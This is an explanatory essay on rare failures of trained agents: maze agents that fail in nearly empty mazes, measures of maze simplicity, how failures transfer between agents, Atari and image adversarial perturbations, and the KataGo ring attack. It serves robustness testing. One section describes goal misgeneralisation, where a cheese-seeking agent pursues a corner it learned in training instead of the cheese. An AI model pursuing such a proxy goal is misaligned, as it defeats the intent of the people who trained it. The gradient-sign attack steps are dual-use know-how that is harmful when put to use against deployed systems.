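The main result of Ruderman and colleagues is that an agent that performs at human level on average almost always fails in some mazes. A chart by Kohli and colleagues shows this by sorting mazes by the agent's failure probability, which is low for most mazes and close to 1 for a small group. Two example paths appear next to these results, one leading through a complicated maze and the other going wrong in a very simple one.

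The failure rates in the small group are close to 1 rather than 0.3, which matters because an agent that fails in 30% of episodes may just be slow or unlucky. If it fails nearly every time, even though it picks its actions partly at random, something in its behaviour must be keeping it away from the goal. The failures persisted after the researchers removed many of the walls, so clutter isn't the reason. The resulting mazes look easy, and how surprising the failures are depends on what "simple" means.

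### Measuring how simple a maze is

The number of walls, the obvious measure, is the same for every maze on a given grid that has exactly one route between any two cells. If the grid has n cells and E borders between neighbouring cells, such a maze always has n − 1 open borders and E − n + 1 walls. A 5 by 5 grid has 25 cells and 40 borders, so a plain winding corridor and a maze with many dead ends both have 16 walls.

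The length of the shortest path is another measure, but it leaves out the searching an agent must do when it doesn't already know the way. To include that searching, a tester can run a scripted explorer in the maze and count its moves.

The table does this for three mazes on a 5 by 5 grid. Both explorers start in the top-left corner, facing right, and sense only the walls of their own cell. The wall follower keeps the wall on its right. The depth-first explorer records which cells it has visited. It moves into an unvisited neighbouring cell whenever it can, trying straight ahead first, then right, then left. Otherwise it backtracks until it reaches a cell with an unvisited neighbour.

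| Maze | Inner walls | Shortest path | Wall follower | Depth-first explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral corridor, goal at the centre | 16 | 24 moves | 24 moves | 24 moves |
| Corridor along the top with five dead ends leading down, goal at the foot of the first | 16 | 4 moves | 4 moves | 44 moves |
| Empty room, goal at the centre | 0 | 4 moves | never arrives | 24 moves |

For every pair of mazes in the table, which one is simpler depends on the measure. The empty room is the extreme case, because a person would see the goal and walk to it, while the wall follower circles the edge forever. The wall follower always solves a maze that has only one route between any two cells, but it never solves the same maze once all the walls are removed. An agent with a similar habit would look excellent in training if its training mazes had no loops.

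The depth-first explorer can help show that a maze is fair. It needs at most 2(n − 1) moves to visit all n reachable cells, which is 98 moves in a 5 by 10 maze. Mirowski and colleagues used 3,600-step episodes for a maze of that size. That allows about 37 steps for each move to a neighbouring cell, so an agent that searched systematically would probably have time to spare.

Whether a program can solve a maze also depends on what it senses. *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (2019) compares a learned agent with a classic modular navigation program. With colour images and depth readings, the classic program beat the learned agent by a large margin. Without depth readings, it failed catastrophically in the same environments. A person who saw only low-resolution colour images did better than both, even when the programs had depth readings, their exact position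 and an approximate map. Human play is therefore a fairer comparison than the classic program for an agent that sees only colour images.

Wall count can be as poor a guide to how hard a maze is for a trained agent as it is for the wall follower. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) ran a quality-diversity search against a fixed agent in flat grid mazes. Their table arranged the mazes by number of wall cells, from 0 to 256, and by the length of the agent's path, averaged over 50 episodes, with 648 standing for a failure to reach the goal. The agent got stuck in the top half of one maze with very few walls and ran out of time, but it reached the goal in a cluttered maze with several dead ends.

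These two mazes were picked from a large collection, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is. But they come from a different research group and involve a different kind of agent, which makes it less likely that the DeepMind result was a peculiarity of one laboratory's software. The agent was also trained with ACCEL, a method that seeks out mazes with high regret, so it wasn't a weak one.

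Bhatt and colleagues also trained a network to predict both numbers from a picture of the maze. It was off by less than half a cell for the walls and by 97 steps for the path. A version that didn't first predict which cells the agent would visit was off by 152 steps. Part of the error comes from the scale, since wrongly guessing whether the agent arrives at all can add hundreds of steps. Even so, the network predicted the agent's performance poorly from the layout alone.

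People who design test mazes by hand tend to choose ones that look difficult, and would see little use in testing an agent on an almost empty grid. The test set in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) includes a spiral labyrinth, a maze of sixteen rooms, and several mazes in which the agent has to back out of dead ends.

### Simple for people, unfamiliar to the agent

A maze with hardly any walls may be one that the agent has practically never seen. Suppose that a generator walls off each of the 40 borders in a 5 by 5 grid independently, with a probability of 0.4. The chance that it produces a maze with at most two walls is

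0.6⁴⁰ × (1 + 40 × ⅔ + 780 × 4/9) ≈ 0.0000005,

or about one in two million. A generator that leaves exactly one route between any two cells never produces one. People find such mazes simple because they contain so little, and a random process that scatters many walls rarely leaves so little behind.

Performance can drop quickly as mazes become less familiar. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes two agents that learned with the same algorithm and settings. One trained on randomised 2 by 2 mazes, the other on a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The researchers then tested both on four types of maze, each less like the 2 by 2 mazes than the last. Despite the variety in its training, the first agent did considerably worse as soon as the mazes grew to 3 by 3. The curriculum agent was weaker on the 2 by 2 mazes, but its performance fell much less, and on a circular maze the two performed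 nearly the same.

In that experiment the unfamiliar mazes were also harder, so difficulty may account for some of the drop. Ruderman and colleagues' simplified mazes don't have this problem, because they are unfamiliar but not hard in any ordinary sense.

Rarity explains why training never corrected a bad habit, but not what the habit is. Agents can handle many mazes they have never seen, and nearly all the random mazes in which these agents did well were new to them.

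### What keeps the agent from the goal

Weak memory is a plausible cause of these failures. The agent that Dhiman and colleagues trained on 1,000 mazes was no faster on later visits to the goal even in ten mazes from its own training set, so unfamiliar layouts can't fully explain why it made so little use of what it had seen. Changing the wall textures or removing the apples made a negligible difference to its results in unseen mazes, so neither seems to be the cause.

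But forgetting the way back is different from never arriving. In the large maze of Mirowski and colleagues, the agent without memory found the goal in more episodes than the highest-scoring agent did. A little arithmetic shows why poor memory on its own is an unlikely cause of near-total failure. Suppose the only way to the goal leads through one doorway, which the agent passes m times in an episode, and that it goes in with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. Its failure probability is then

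f = (1 − p)^m.

If an agent has 30 chances to enter the doorway and a 5% probability of going in each time, it fails in about 21% of episodes. To fail in 95% of episodes, its probability of going in each time would have to be below 0.2%. An agent that merely forgot where it had been would keep getting chances to enter and would eventually take one. An agent that fails almost every time must either hardly ever come near the doorway or have a strong tendency to pass it by.

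Memory may still be part of the cause. If an agent has no usable memory and a nearly deterministic policy, it makes the same wrong turn every time it sees the same view, and so keeps repeating the same loop. A better memory or slightly more random actions could prevent this.

Other navigation agents have also circled like this. For *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021), researchers watched 300 episodes in which an agent had to find a given kind of object in a large simulated environment, and they sorted its 125 failures by hand. In one group of failures, the agent looped over the same places or kept backtracking. The researchers note that a person would not circle repeatedly inside a room as these agents did. A variant of the agent failed 151 times, and its most common new problem was giving up early. Two closely related agents can therefore fail in quite different ways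 on the same task.

An agent may loop because it habitually follows walls or because it has a poor memory. A tester could tell the two apart by interfering with the agent in the failing maze, for instance by making its actions more random for a few seconds. If this got a forgetful agent past the doorway, it would have a good chance of reaching the goal, whereas a wall follower would soon return to the nearest wall. The goal's position would matter too, because a wall follower finds goals along the outer wall but misses those in the middle, however often the tester repeats the experiment.

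A software fault, such as a doorway too narrow for the agent's body or a goal inside a wall, could also produce a failure probability near 1. This is easy to check in the stripped-down mazes, because they have so few walls left that a person can see whether the way is clear and walk it in the game. Finding that other agents fail in the same maze doesn't rule out a fault, since a blocked doorway would stop them too.

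"Artefact of the generator" can also mean a failure caused by how the generator distributes training mazes. This is close to what Ruderman and colleagues were looking for, since they asked whether that distribution contains important biases that lead to failures. If the agent goes past a doorway because the generator never put a goal behind one like it, the failure comes from the generator but is still a real failure of the agent.

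The evidence counts most clearly against difficulty as the explanation for the failures, and it also counts against poor memory as the sole cause. The explanation that best fits the facts is that the agents learned a habit that worked in the training mazes, so training never corrected it. So far, this is an inference from how the agents fail. A direct test would be to change the training mazes and see whether the failures go away.

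### Lost, or heading for the wrong place

An agent can also navigate well but miss the goal because it is heading somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in procedurally generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It had learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

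This agent's scores look just like a lost agent's, but instead of wandering, it takes a sensible route to the same spot in one maze after another. Moving the cheese to that spot makes the agent succeed again at once. The same change would not help an agent that can't get through a certain doorway, unless the new spot happened to be on its side of the doorway.

The false goal can also be something other than a place. In another version of the experiment, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, and the test made the agent choose between two visual cues, so location did not favour either interpretation of its task. In the original experiment, the larger the region in which the cheese could appear during training, the better the agent did when the cheese could be anywhere.

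A little variety may not be enough, though. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and lies outside the corner in 1% of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce either this policy or one that goes to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* shows formally that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training only approximately maximises the expected score. In a maze where the corner policy misses the cheese, its regret is the full 1, so the paper favours minimising the largest expected regret instead.

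The failures Ruderman and colleagues found look more like failures of ability than signs of a wrong goal. An agent that headed for one fixed spot could hardly reach a human-level average in mazes that change from episode to episode. The failures also depended on the layout, whereas the cheese agent goes wrong in almost any maze where the cheese isn't in the corner or on the way there. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) likewise lists the maze study under robustness (designing systems that withstand disturbances) rather than specification (defining what a system is for).

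Some habits could be described as either a weak search strategy or a wrong goal. If the goals in the training mazes were mostly at the ends of corridors, an agent might learn to visit corridor ends. In an open maze, it would then search efficiently but in the wrong places. Which description to use is partly a matter of taste, but the distinction has practical consequences, because more training in the same mazes would only strengthen the habit, while putting the goal in new positions would discourage it.

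### The objection that such mazes are too rare to matter

If random sampling almost never finds a maze where the agent fails, an agent that plays random mazes will almost never meet one. In a game, a failure means one lost episode. Rare failures therefore matter little for an agent that will only play mazes from its own generator, and a developer with limited time should probably work on the common failures first.

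An agent that can't cross a nearly empty maze has plainly not learned to navigate as generally as its average score suggests, so Ruderman and colleagues don't base their case on how common such failures are. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* raises a related worry that the worlds generators produce may be unevenly spread, with many that are alike or simplistic. This can teach agents undesirable behaviour and make testers overconfident, since they usually draw their test worlds from the same generator.

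The frequency of a maze also depends on the generator, and may be different where an agent is used. Suppose that mazes in which the agent fails make up one in a million of the generator's mazes but one in 20 of the places where the agent will work. They would add 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate in a test on the generator's mazes, but 5 points in use. Such a gap is easy to imagine for a robot, since open, sparsely furnished spaces are common in real buildings. It remains a supposition for these agents, which only played a maze game.

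A failure can do enough harm to matter even if it doesn't become more frequent. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives the example of a carmaker for whom one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without fault. If the car causes more than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would do better to keep it off the road. A failure that adds one accident every 50 million miles would therefore be enough reason not to deploy the car, even though it would be invisible in almost any average.

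Both replies give a tester reason to look for rare failures, but neither shows that every maze found by a search is important. A maze that couldn't arise in training or in use is interesting only for what it reveals about the agent's habits, and a tester would have to show that the same habit causes trouble in environments that do occur.

### Whether later agents fail in the same way

The closest later parallel is the agent of Bhatt and colleagues, which got stuck in a nearly empty maze in 2022. Most other studies of navigation agents report how often an agent succeeds in a fixed set of tests, and for years success rates were low enough that nobody needed a search to find failures. The learned agent in *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* did only slightly better than a program that headed straight for the goal. The agents in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration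 Enable ObjectNav* found the object in about 55% of episodes. The DeepMind agents' failures were harder to notice because their average performance was at human level.

Large models trained on images and text are a new kind of navigation agent. They have general knowledge but may never have practised in a maze. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tests five of them in two-dimensional mazes, some of which contain mechanisms such as switches. Three of the models solved a combined 6 of 150 episodes (4%), and the other two, which are newer frontier models, solved 18 of 100.

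The causes of failure are easier to separate in this test than in a random maze, because the researchers can change one mechanism at a time while keeping the graphics, available actions and scoring the same. A program that knows the complete state of each maze calculates its difficulty and how much partial credit an attempt deserves. This makes it much clearer which mazes count as simple, at least in terms of how much a perfectly informed player would have to do.

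The researchers traced the three earlier models' failures to the number of steps a solution required, trouble discovering what objects do, and a characteristic way in which each model's attempts ended. The number of steps affected the two newer models far less, but neither solved any maze that contained a switch.

This differs from the failures that Ruderman and colleagues found. The earlier agents had all the knowledge their task required and failed because of how a few walls were arranged. The newer models failed wherever they had to discover a rule, so a tester can notice the problem with a few mazes that contain switches, without a search. A low average can also hide failures caused by layout. When a model solves fewer than one maze in five, one more unsolved maze doesn't stand out, even if its layout would defeat a much better model too.

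The cause of the trouble with switches is still unknown. A model might misread the picture, or it might identify the switch correctly but fail to plan to use it. The researchers propose rebuilding the same mazes in text, which would separate perception from planning, and adding unfamiliar mechanisms that look different. They also propose recreating the mazes in a three-dimensional simulation, where a model that had solved the flat version would have to navigate with new images and actions.

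## Whether one agent's failures transfer to others

Finding mazes in which one agent fails doesn't show whether other agents would fail there too. A failure limited to one network could be an accident of its weights that retraining might remove, but if other agents fail in the same maze, the cause is probably something they share. Ruderman and colleagues found that the failures of their maze agents transferred to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures.

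### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer, a tester searches against agent A, freezes the mazes that the search finds, and runs agent B in them. What counts is how far B falls below its own average on random mazes:

drop(B) = J_avg(B) − J_found(B),

where J_found(B) is B's expected score averaged over the mazes found by searching against A.

B's raw score would be misleading because agents differ a good deal in general ability, even when they are trained the same way. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares agents that learned to reach given goals in an 8 by 8 environment. They had the same architecture, update rule and distribution of training goals, and differed only in their random seed, which is the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance events in training. Their success rates in evaluation ranged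 from about 0.26 to 0.67. A success rate of 0.26 in the found mazes would be a drop of 0.41 for the best of these agents and no drop for the worst. Training scores are a poor substitute for evaluation scores as a baseline. Two of the agents had the same training success of 0.36, but they reached 0.64 and 0.49 in evaluation.

The baseline also has to come from the same kind of test as the result it is compared with. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robots that improve through practice, reports that the robots succeed more often in practice than in the final test. During practice the system resets the scene itself and rarely creates the hard starting positions that a human operator sets up. Using practice scores as the baseline would therefore make almost any test result look like a drop.

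The winner's curse affects A's scores in the found mazes but not B's, because nobody used B's scores to choose the mazes. B's scores need no correction as long as the tester reports every maze, including those in which B did well. But mazes from a single search are near copies of each other, so the tester needs several searches that start from different random mazes.

B may also do badly in a found maze just because the maze is unfamiliar. Many rounds of small alterations can take a maze outside the generator's range. A sham search can control for this by altering walls for the same number of rounds but keeping one maze at random each time, without looking at A's score. If B does just as badly in the sham mazes, its failures in the found mazes don't show that it shares a weakness with A.

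### Telling a shared weakness from a hard maze

A scripted program is a useful third participant. In this invented example, the search ran against agent A, and each entry is the success rate over many new episodes with random starting points.

| Agent | Random mazes | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learned agent B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
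| Wall follower | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

In maze 3, B's score is only 0.02 below its average, so the failure is specific to A. In maze 1, B's score drops by 0.75, even though an untrained program with no memory almost always gets through. So the maze is easy, and A and B share a weakness.

Maze 2 is harder to interpret because all three fail. The maze may be hard for everyone, or the goal may be in the middle of a room, where a wall follower never goes. The wall follower's failure is therefore only weak evidence that a maze is hard, although its success does prove that a maze is manageable. For maze 2 the tester should use a second control, such as the depth-first explorer or a person.

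Some of B's failures will coincide with A's by chance. If B nearly always fails in 1% of random mazes, then 20 mazes unrelated to B's weaknesses should include about 0.2 such mazes. Chance would not explain B failing in 12 of the 20.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose agent A fails in 1% of random mazes and agent B fails in 10%, including every maze where A fails. Then all of A's failures transfer to B, but only a tenth of B's transfer to A, simply because B is the weaker agent.

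Real comparisons also include cases that are hard for every agent. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) tests several coordinators, programs that direct a group of systems during a simulated fire, on the same 1,000 simulations in each scenario. In the Pyrenees every coordinator did badly, with mean scores between −0.122 and 0.018. On Salamis, a Greek island that none of them had trained on, the means ranged from 0.381 to 0.824. A low score on Salamis is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem with a particular coordinator than a low score in the Pyrenees.

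Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for common failures across learning algorithms. They tested three agents on each of three simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a car out of a valley), using eight algorithms in all. For each agent, they tried up to 100,000 starting conditions and plotted the ones that led to failure. Many failures formed solid blocks in these plots. Within a task, the blocks appeared across the different algorithms in the regions where the task is hardest, which for the pole means high starting speeds.

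Lin and colleagues conclude that failures of this kind depend mostly on the environment and hardly on the agent, so testers can start with the hard regions whatever the algorithm. This is weak evidence that the agents share a bad habit, because difficulty alone could produce the same blocks of failures. Lin and colleagues also found isolated failures away from the hard regions, which are more like a good agent's failure in a nearly empty maze, but the pattern they report across algorithms concerns the blocks. In the maze study, some of the mazes were so simple that difficulty for all agents is an unlikely explanation for the transfer.

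### Four ways in which two agents can differ

The more two agents differ, the more surprising it is when one agent's failure transfers to the other. But even agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different habits, as *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for robots that insert a peg into a hole. Some policies learned to turn the peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and was prone to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added noise to their actions, and chose the one that succeeded most often. A failure caused by such a habit needn't recur in an agent trained with another seed.

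Agents can also differ in their hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the size of each weight update. Mirowski and colleagues ran 64 copies of each navigation agent with settings drawn at random from the same range. Designs with side tasks got good results in more of the copies, so they were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The comparison used total reward, which doesn't show whether the copies failed in the same places. A tester could use a set of 64 copies to study transfer by searching for mazes where one copy fails, then running the other 63 in those mazes.

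The maze study most directly covers transfer to a different architecture. Its result also has some bearing on new seeds, because two networks of different shapes can't start from the same weights. The search didn't use the second agent, so it couldn't fit the mazes to that agent's weaknesses. Failures can transfer even if the second agent sometimes succeeds. For example, if agent B succeeds in 90% of episodes on average but in only 40% in the mazes where agent A fails, A's failures have transferred to B.

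A failure may not transfer between agents whose designs differ enough. *SEAR* compares two ways of controlling a robot: a code policy, which is an ordinary program written by an AI model, and a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The code policy locates the object again before every move, so it can correct for many hardware faults. One such policy succeeded in 94.4% of standard tests and 66.0% of tests with hardware faults. But this method relies on the camera staying in place, and code policies fail when someone moves it. The neural network loses only part of its success when the camera moves, so it doesn't share the code policies' worst failure, even though it was trained on their demonstrations.

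The fourth difference is in the training distribution. The maze result provides little evidence about it because it covers agents for a single maze task. In *Brittle by Design?*, performance depended heavily on the training scenario. The coordinator trained only on the easiest scenario came last on Salamis, scoring 0.381, behind both baselines. The one trained on the hardest scenario beat the baselines on that scenario and on the easiest one. Where agents fail can evidently depend on where they were trained, so shared training mazes are a plausible reason for failures that transfer.

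### What the agents might have in common

If no training maze contains a loop, following walls works for every agent, so changing the network's architecture would not remove the habit. The cheese experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also suggest that failures come from the training data, since agents failed less often when cheese positions varied more in training.

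The learning method is a second candidate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* compares ordinary training, which maximises the expected score, with training that minimises the largest expected regret. Minimising regret is guaranteed, in an idealised limit, to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. It made agents more robust in experiments, but they still sometimes learned the wrong goal. In practice, regret-based methods such as ACCEL also choose which mazes the agent trains on, so the comparison changes the training mazes as well as the objective.

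The agents may also share a memory limit. Two networks can store information in quite different ways and still both forget where they have been after a few hundred steps. That would explain transfer between architectures equally well, at least for failures that involve forgetting.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. It would use two maze generators, one that never makes loops and one that often does; two learning algorithms, such as an actor-critic method and Q-learning; and two kinds of memory, such as an LSTM and an external store. That gives eight designs, and training each with three seeds gives 24 agents. The tester then runs 20 separate searches against one agent of each design and tests all 24 agents in the resulting 160 mazes.

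At 6,000 episodes each, the searches take 960,000 episodes, and running each agent for 30 episodes in each maze adds another 115,200. A desktop machine that needs about 11 seconds for a three-minute episode would take roughly 134 days to run them all, and 100 machines would take less than two days. These estimates exclude the agents' training and their own computations. The searches take up most of the time, and testing one more agent in a finished maze adds only 30 episodes.

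Comparisons are useful when the designs differ in only one respect. Suppose the average drop is 0.7 between agents that differ only in their seed. If it stays near 0.7 when the memory or the algorithm changes, but falls to 0.1 when the maze generator changes, the training mazes are the main cause of the shared failures. These comparisons can also reveal causes that work together. For instance, agents trained in loop-free mazes might learn wall following only if they have a poor memory, because the others learn something better. In that case, changing either the generator or the memory would reduce transfer.

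### Atari agents with shared weak spots

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, measured transfer for a different sort of failure in Atari games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical description of a task such as a game.) The game itself stays the same, and the change is to the image that the agent receives. Korkmaz took one random frame, calculated a small change that would push the agent towards a different action, and added the same change to every frame of another episode. That episode could belong to a different game. The harm is

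impact = (S_clean − S_changed) / (S_clean − S_worst),

where S_clean is the agent's normal score, S_changed its score with the altered images, and S_worst the score from choosing the worst action every time. As a control, Korkmaz kept the changes so small that random noise of the same size did hardly any harm.

Korkmaz calculated the changes with two methods, ENR and Carlini–Wagner. ENR alters fewer pixels. The table gives the average impact over ten episodes.

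| Game in which the agent played | Random noise | Change from the same game (ENR) | Change from another game (ENR) | Change from another game (Carlini–Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
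| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Changes made with ENR transferred to all six games, but those made with the Carlini–Wagner method did no more harm than noise in three of them. A tester who had used only the Carlini–Wagner method would have reached a much weaker conclusion about transfer. Transfer was somewhat asymmetric, though Road Runner shared weaknesses with other games in both directions. In half of the games, a change from another game did at least as much harm as the game's own.

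In James Bond, a single fixed change did more damage (0.61) than a fresh change calculated for every frame (0.10). The fresh changes led to various wrong actions, while the fixed one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In Crazy Climber, a constant push towards one action left the agent stuck where almost any other action would have freed it. Similarly, a maze agent that takes the same wrong turn at every pass fails because one consistent error can do more harm than many different ones.

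Korkmaz also took image changes calculated for ordinary agents and tried them on agents trained to withstand such attacks. Within the same game, the impact was 0.40 in Road Runner, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 1.0 in Pong, compared with 0.06 or less for noise. Korkmaz attributes the shared weaknesses to the games. In this account, agents learn to use patterns in the games that help them choose well but that a tiny change to the image can disturb. A shared learning method could also explain much of the overlap, because the ordinary agents all learned with the same algorithm and the attack-resistant agents learned with a modified version of it. Korkmaz got consistent results with variants of the network, which is evidence that the overlap isn't specific to one architecture.

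Shared failures would be less surprising if harmful changes were common, since a change made for one agent would then be more likely to harm another. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, reports that such changes are more common than worst-case attacks suggest and can be found without access to the network.

### An attack that spread between Go programs

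In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the stones. Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, so, like a very simple maze in which a trained agent fails, it is hard only for the program.

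The same adversary won games against other superhuman programs it had never trained against, though far fewer than against KataGo. Human experts learned the trick and used it successfully, adapting their moves to the opponent. The general weakness therefore seems to have been more widely shared than the adversary's results against those other programs suggest.

A maze study could miss transfer in the same way. A frozen maze has its walls exactly where they make agent A fail, and B might get through because one doorway is slightly easier for it to see. To check for this, a tester can start a new search against B from A's failing mazes. If that search reaches near-total failure in three rounds, while searches from random mazes take twenty, the two agents probably have the same weakness in slightly different forms. This is a separate measurement from the first because the search uses B's scores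 to choose mazes, so the final result must come from fresh episodes.

Researchers later tried to protect Go programs by training them on the attack and by replacing the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variants of the ring. As in the mazes, changing the architecture did not remove the weakness.

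### Testing a system through a substitute

Transfer lets a tester search for failures in a system that is too slow, too costly or too dangerous to run thousands of times. The search runs against a substitute, such as a similar agent in a simulator, and the real system only has to face the mazes that come out. If 30% of the substitute's failing mazes also defeat the real system, ten mazes from separate searches will include at least one real failure with a probability of

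1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Finding a rare failure by drawing mazes at random would take far more runs of the real system.

Every failure confirmed this way is real, however much the substitute differs from the real system. But if the real system passes all ten mazes, the tester has learned little about its safety, because it may have weaknesses that the substitute lacks. An earlier version of the same agent can also be an unreliable substitute, as the out-of-date training records in the parking task showed.

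An attacker can also use a substitute. Because KataGo is public, anyone can practise against it for as long as they like and then try the attacks they find on a program they can't download. Keeping an agent's weights secret offers less protection if it shares its failures with freely available agents.

### Several agents as backup for each other

Transfer is bad news for anyone who hopes that one agent will succeed where another fails. The chance that both fail in a random maze is

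P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

Suppose agents A and B each fail in one maze in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one maze in a million. If half of the mazes that defeat A also defeat B, both fail in one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Adding a third agent with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

The drop measured in mazes found by a search can't be put directly into this formula. A search selects extreme cases, and B's failure rate in those may differ from its rate in the mazes where A would fail in ordinary use. Still, a large drop is a clear sign that the two agents' failures aren't independent.

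A good backup should fail in different places from the main agent, even if its average success rate is lower. The wall follower in the invented table succeeds in only 60% of random mazes, and agent B scores higher. But of the mazes where agent A fails, the wall follower solves mazes 1 and 3, while agent B solves only maze 3. The robots in *SEAR* present a similar choice. The neural network copes better with a moved camera, but it matches the code policies only on groups of tasks for which the code policies had supplied many successful demonstrations. On other tasks it would be a weaker backup, and a designer would have to weigh that against its advantage when the camera moves.

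## How these failures compare with adversarial images

Years before the maze study, researchers in image recognition knew of failures that carry over from one trained network to another. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph that a network correctly labels as a three-toed sloth, with over 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, or 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, the network labels it a race car, again with over 99% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two images. An input built to make a model err is called an adversarial example, and in vision it is most often an image like the altered photograph.

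Kohli and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the maze study, describe their tests of agents as an application of ideas from image classification. They warn that in both fields a weak attack gives a false sense of security. But they also want tests to catch failures that arise naturally, without an attacker. Ruderman and colleagues emphasise these natural failures, presenting their mazes as evidence of where agents have failed to generalise.

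### How to make an adversarial image

Szegedy and colleagues reported the first such images in 2013, using a slow optimisation for each one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that takes a single step. Since x already stands for a maze, let u be the image, written as a list of numbers, and y its correct label. The loss L(u, y) is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker wants a change d that raises the loss as much as possible without altering any number by more than a small limit ε:

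d = ε · sign(∇ᵤ L(u, y))

The gradient ∇ᵤ L measures how the loss would change with a tiny increase in each number in the image. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, so every number moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

In an invented example, a classifier receives an image of four pixels, u = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). It multiplies them by the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4), adds the results and answers "cat" if the sum is above zero. Here the sum is 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.20 = 0.03, so it correctly answers "cat". To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights by ε = 0.05 and raises the others by the same amount. The image becomes (0.55, 0.55, 0.35, 0.55), the sum falls to −0.04, and the answer is wrong.

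With four pixels, a small change can only tip a close call. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01, a change of 0.007 in each number shifts the sum by

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03, because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The attack avoids this cancellation by choosing the sign of each pixel's change, and the attacker needs the gradient to find those signs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%.

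Stronger attacks take many small steps. After each step, they recalculate the gradient and pull back any pixel value that has moved beyond the limit. This procedure, called projected gradient descent (PGD), is still standard.

### How well image classifiers resist in 2026

The leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that they still label correctly after a fixed set of attacks. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and lets attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. An ordinary network there labels 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones. The best entry labels 73.71% of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained that network on attacked images and described it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment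 Studies* (2024).

Some classifiers with high scores on the leaderboard did worse against stronger attacks. One fell from 75.28% against the standard set of attacks to 73.10% against the strongest attack known, and another fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Making an image classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The most robust one is right about 78.80% of unaltered images and 62.12% of images attacked with a limit of 4/255. The best ordinary classifier is right about 91.00% of unaltered images. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but the 30 robust ImageNet models are also 8.5 points less accurate, on average, than ordinary models with the same architecture.

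More computing power alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

### The two cases side by side

| Point of comparison | Adversarial image | Failing maze |
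|---|---|---|
| What the tester alters | The numbers that make up one given image | The walls of a maze |
| Size of the change | At most a fixed limit per number, such as 8/255 | No fixed limit |
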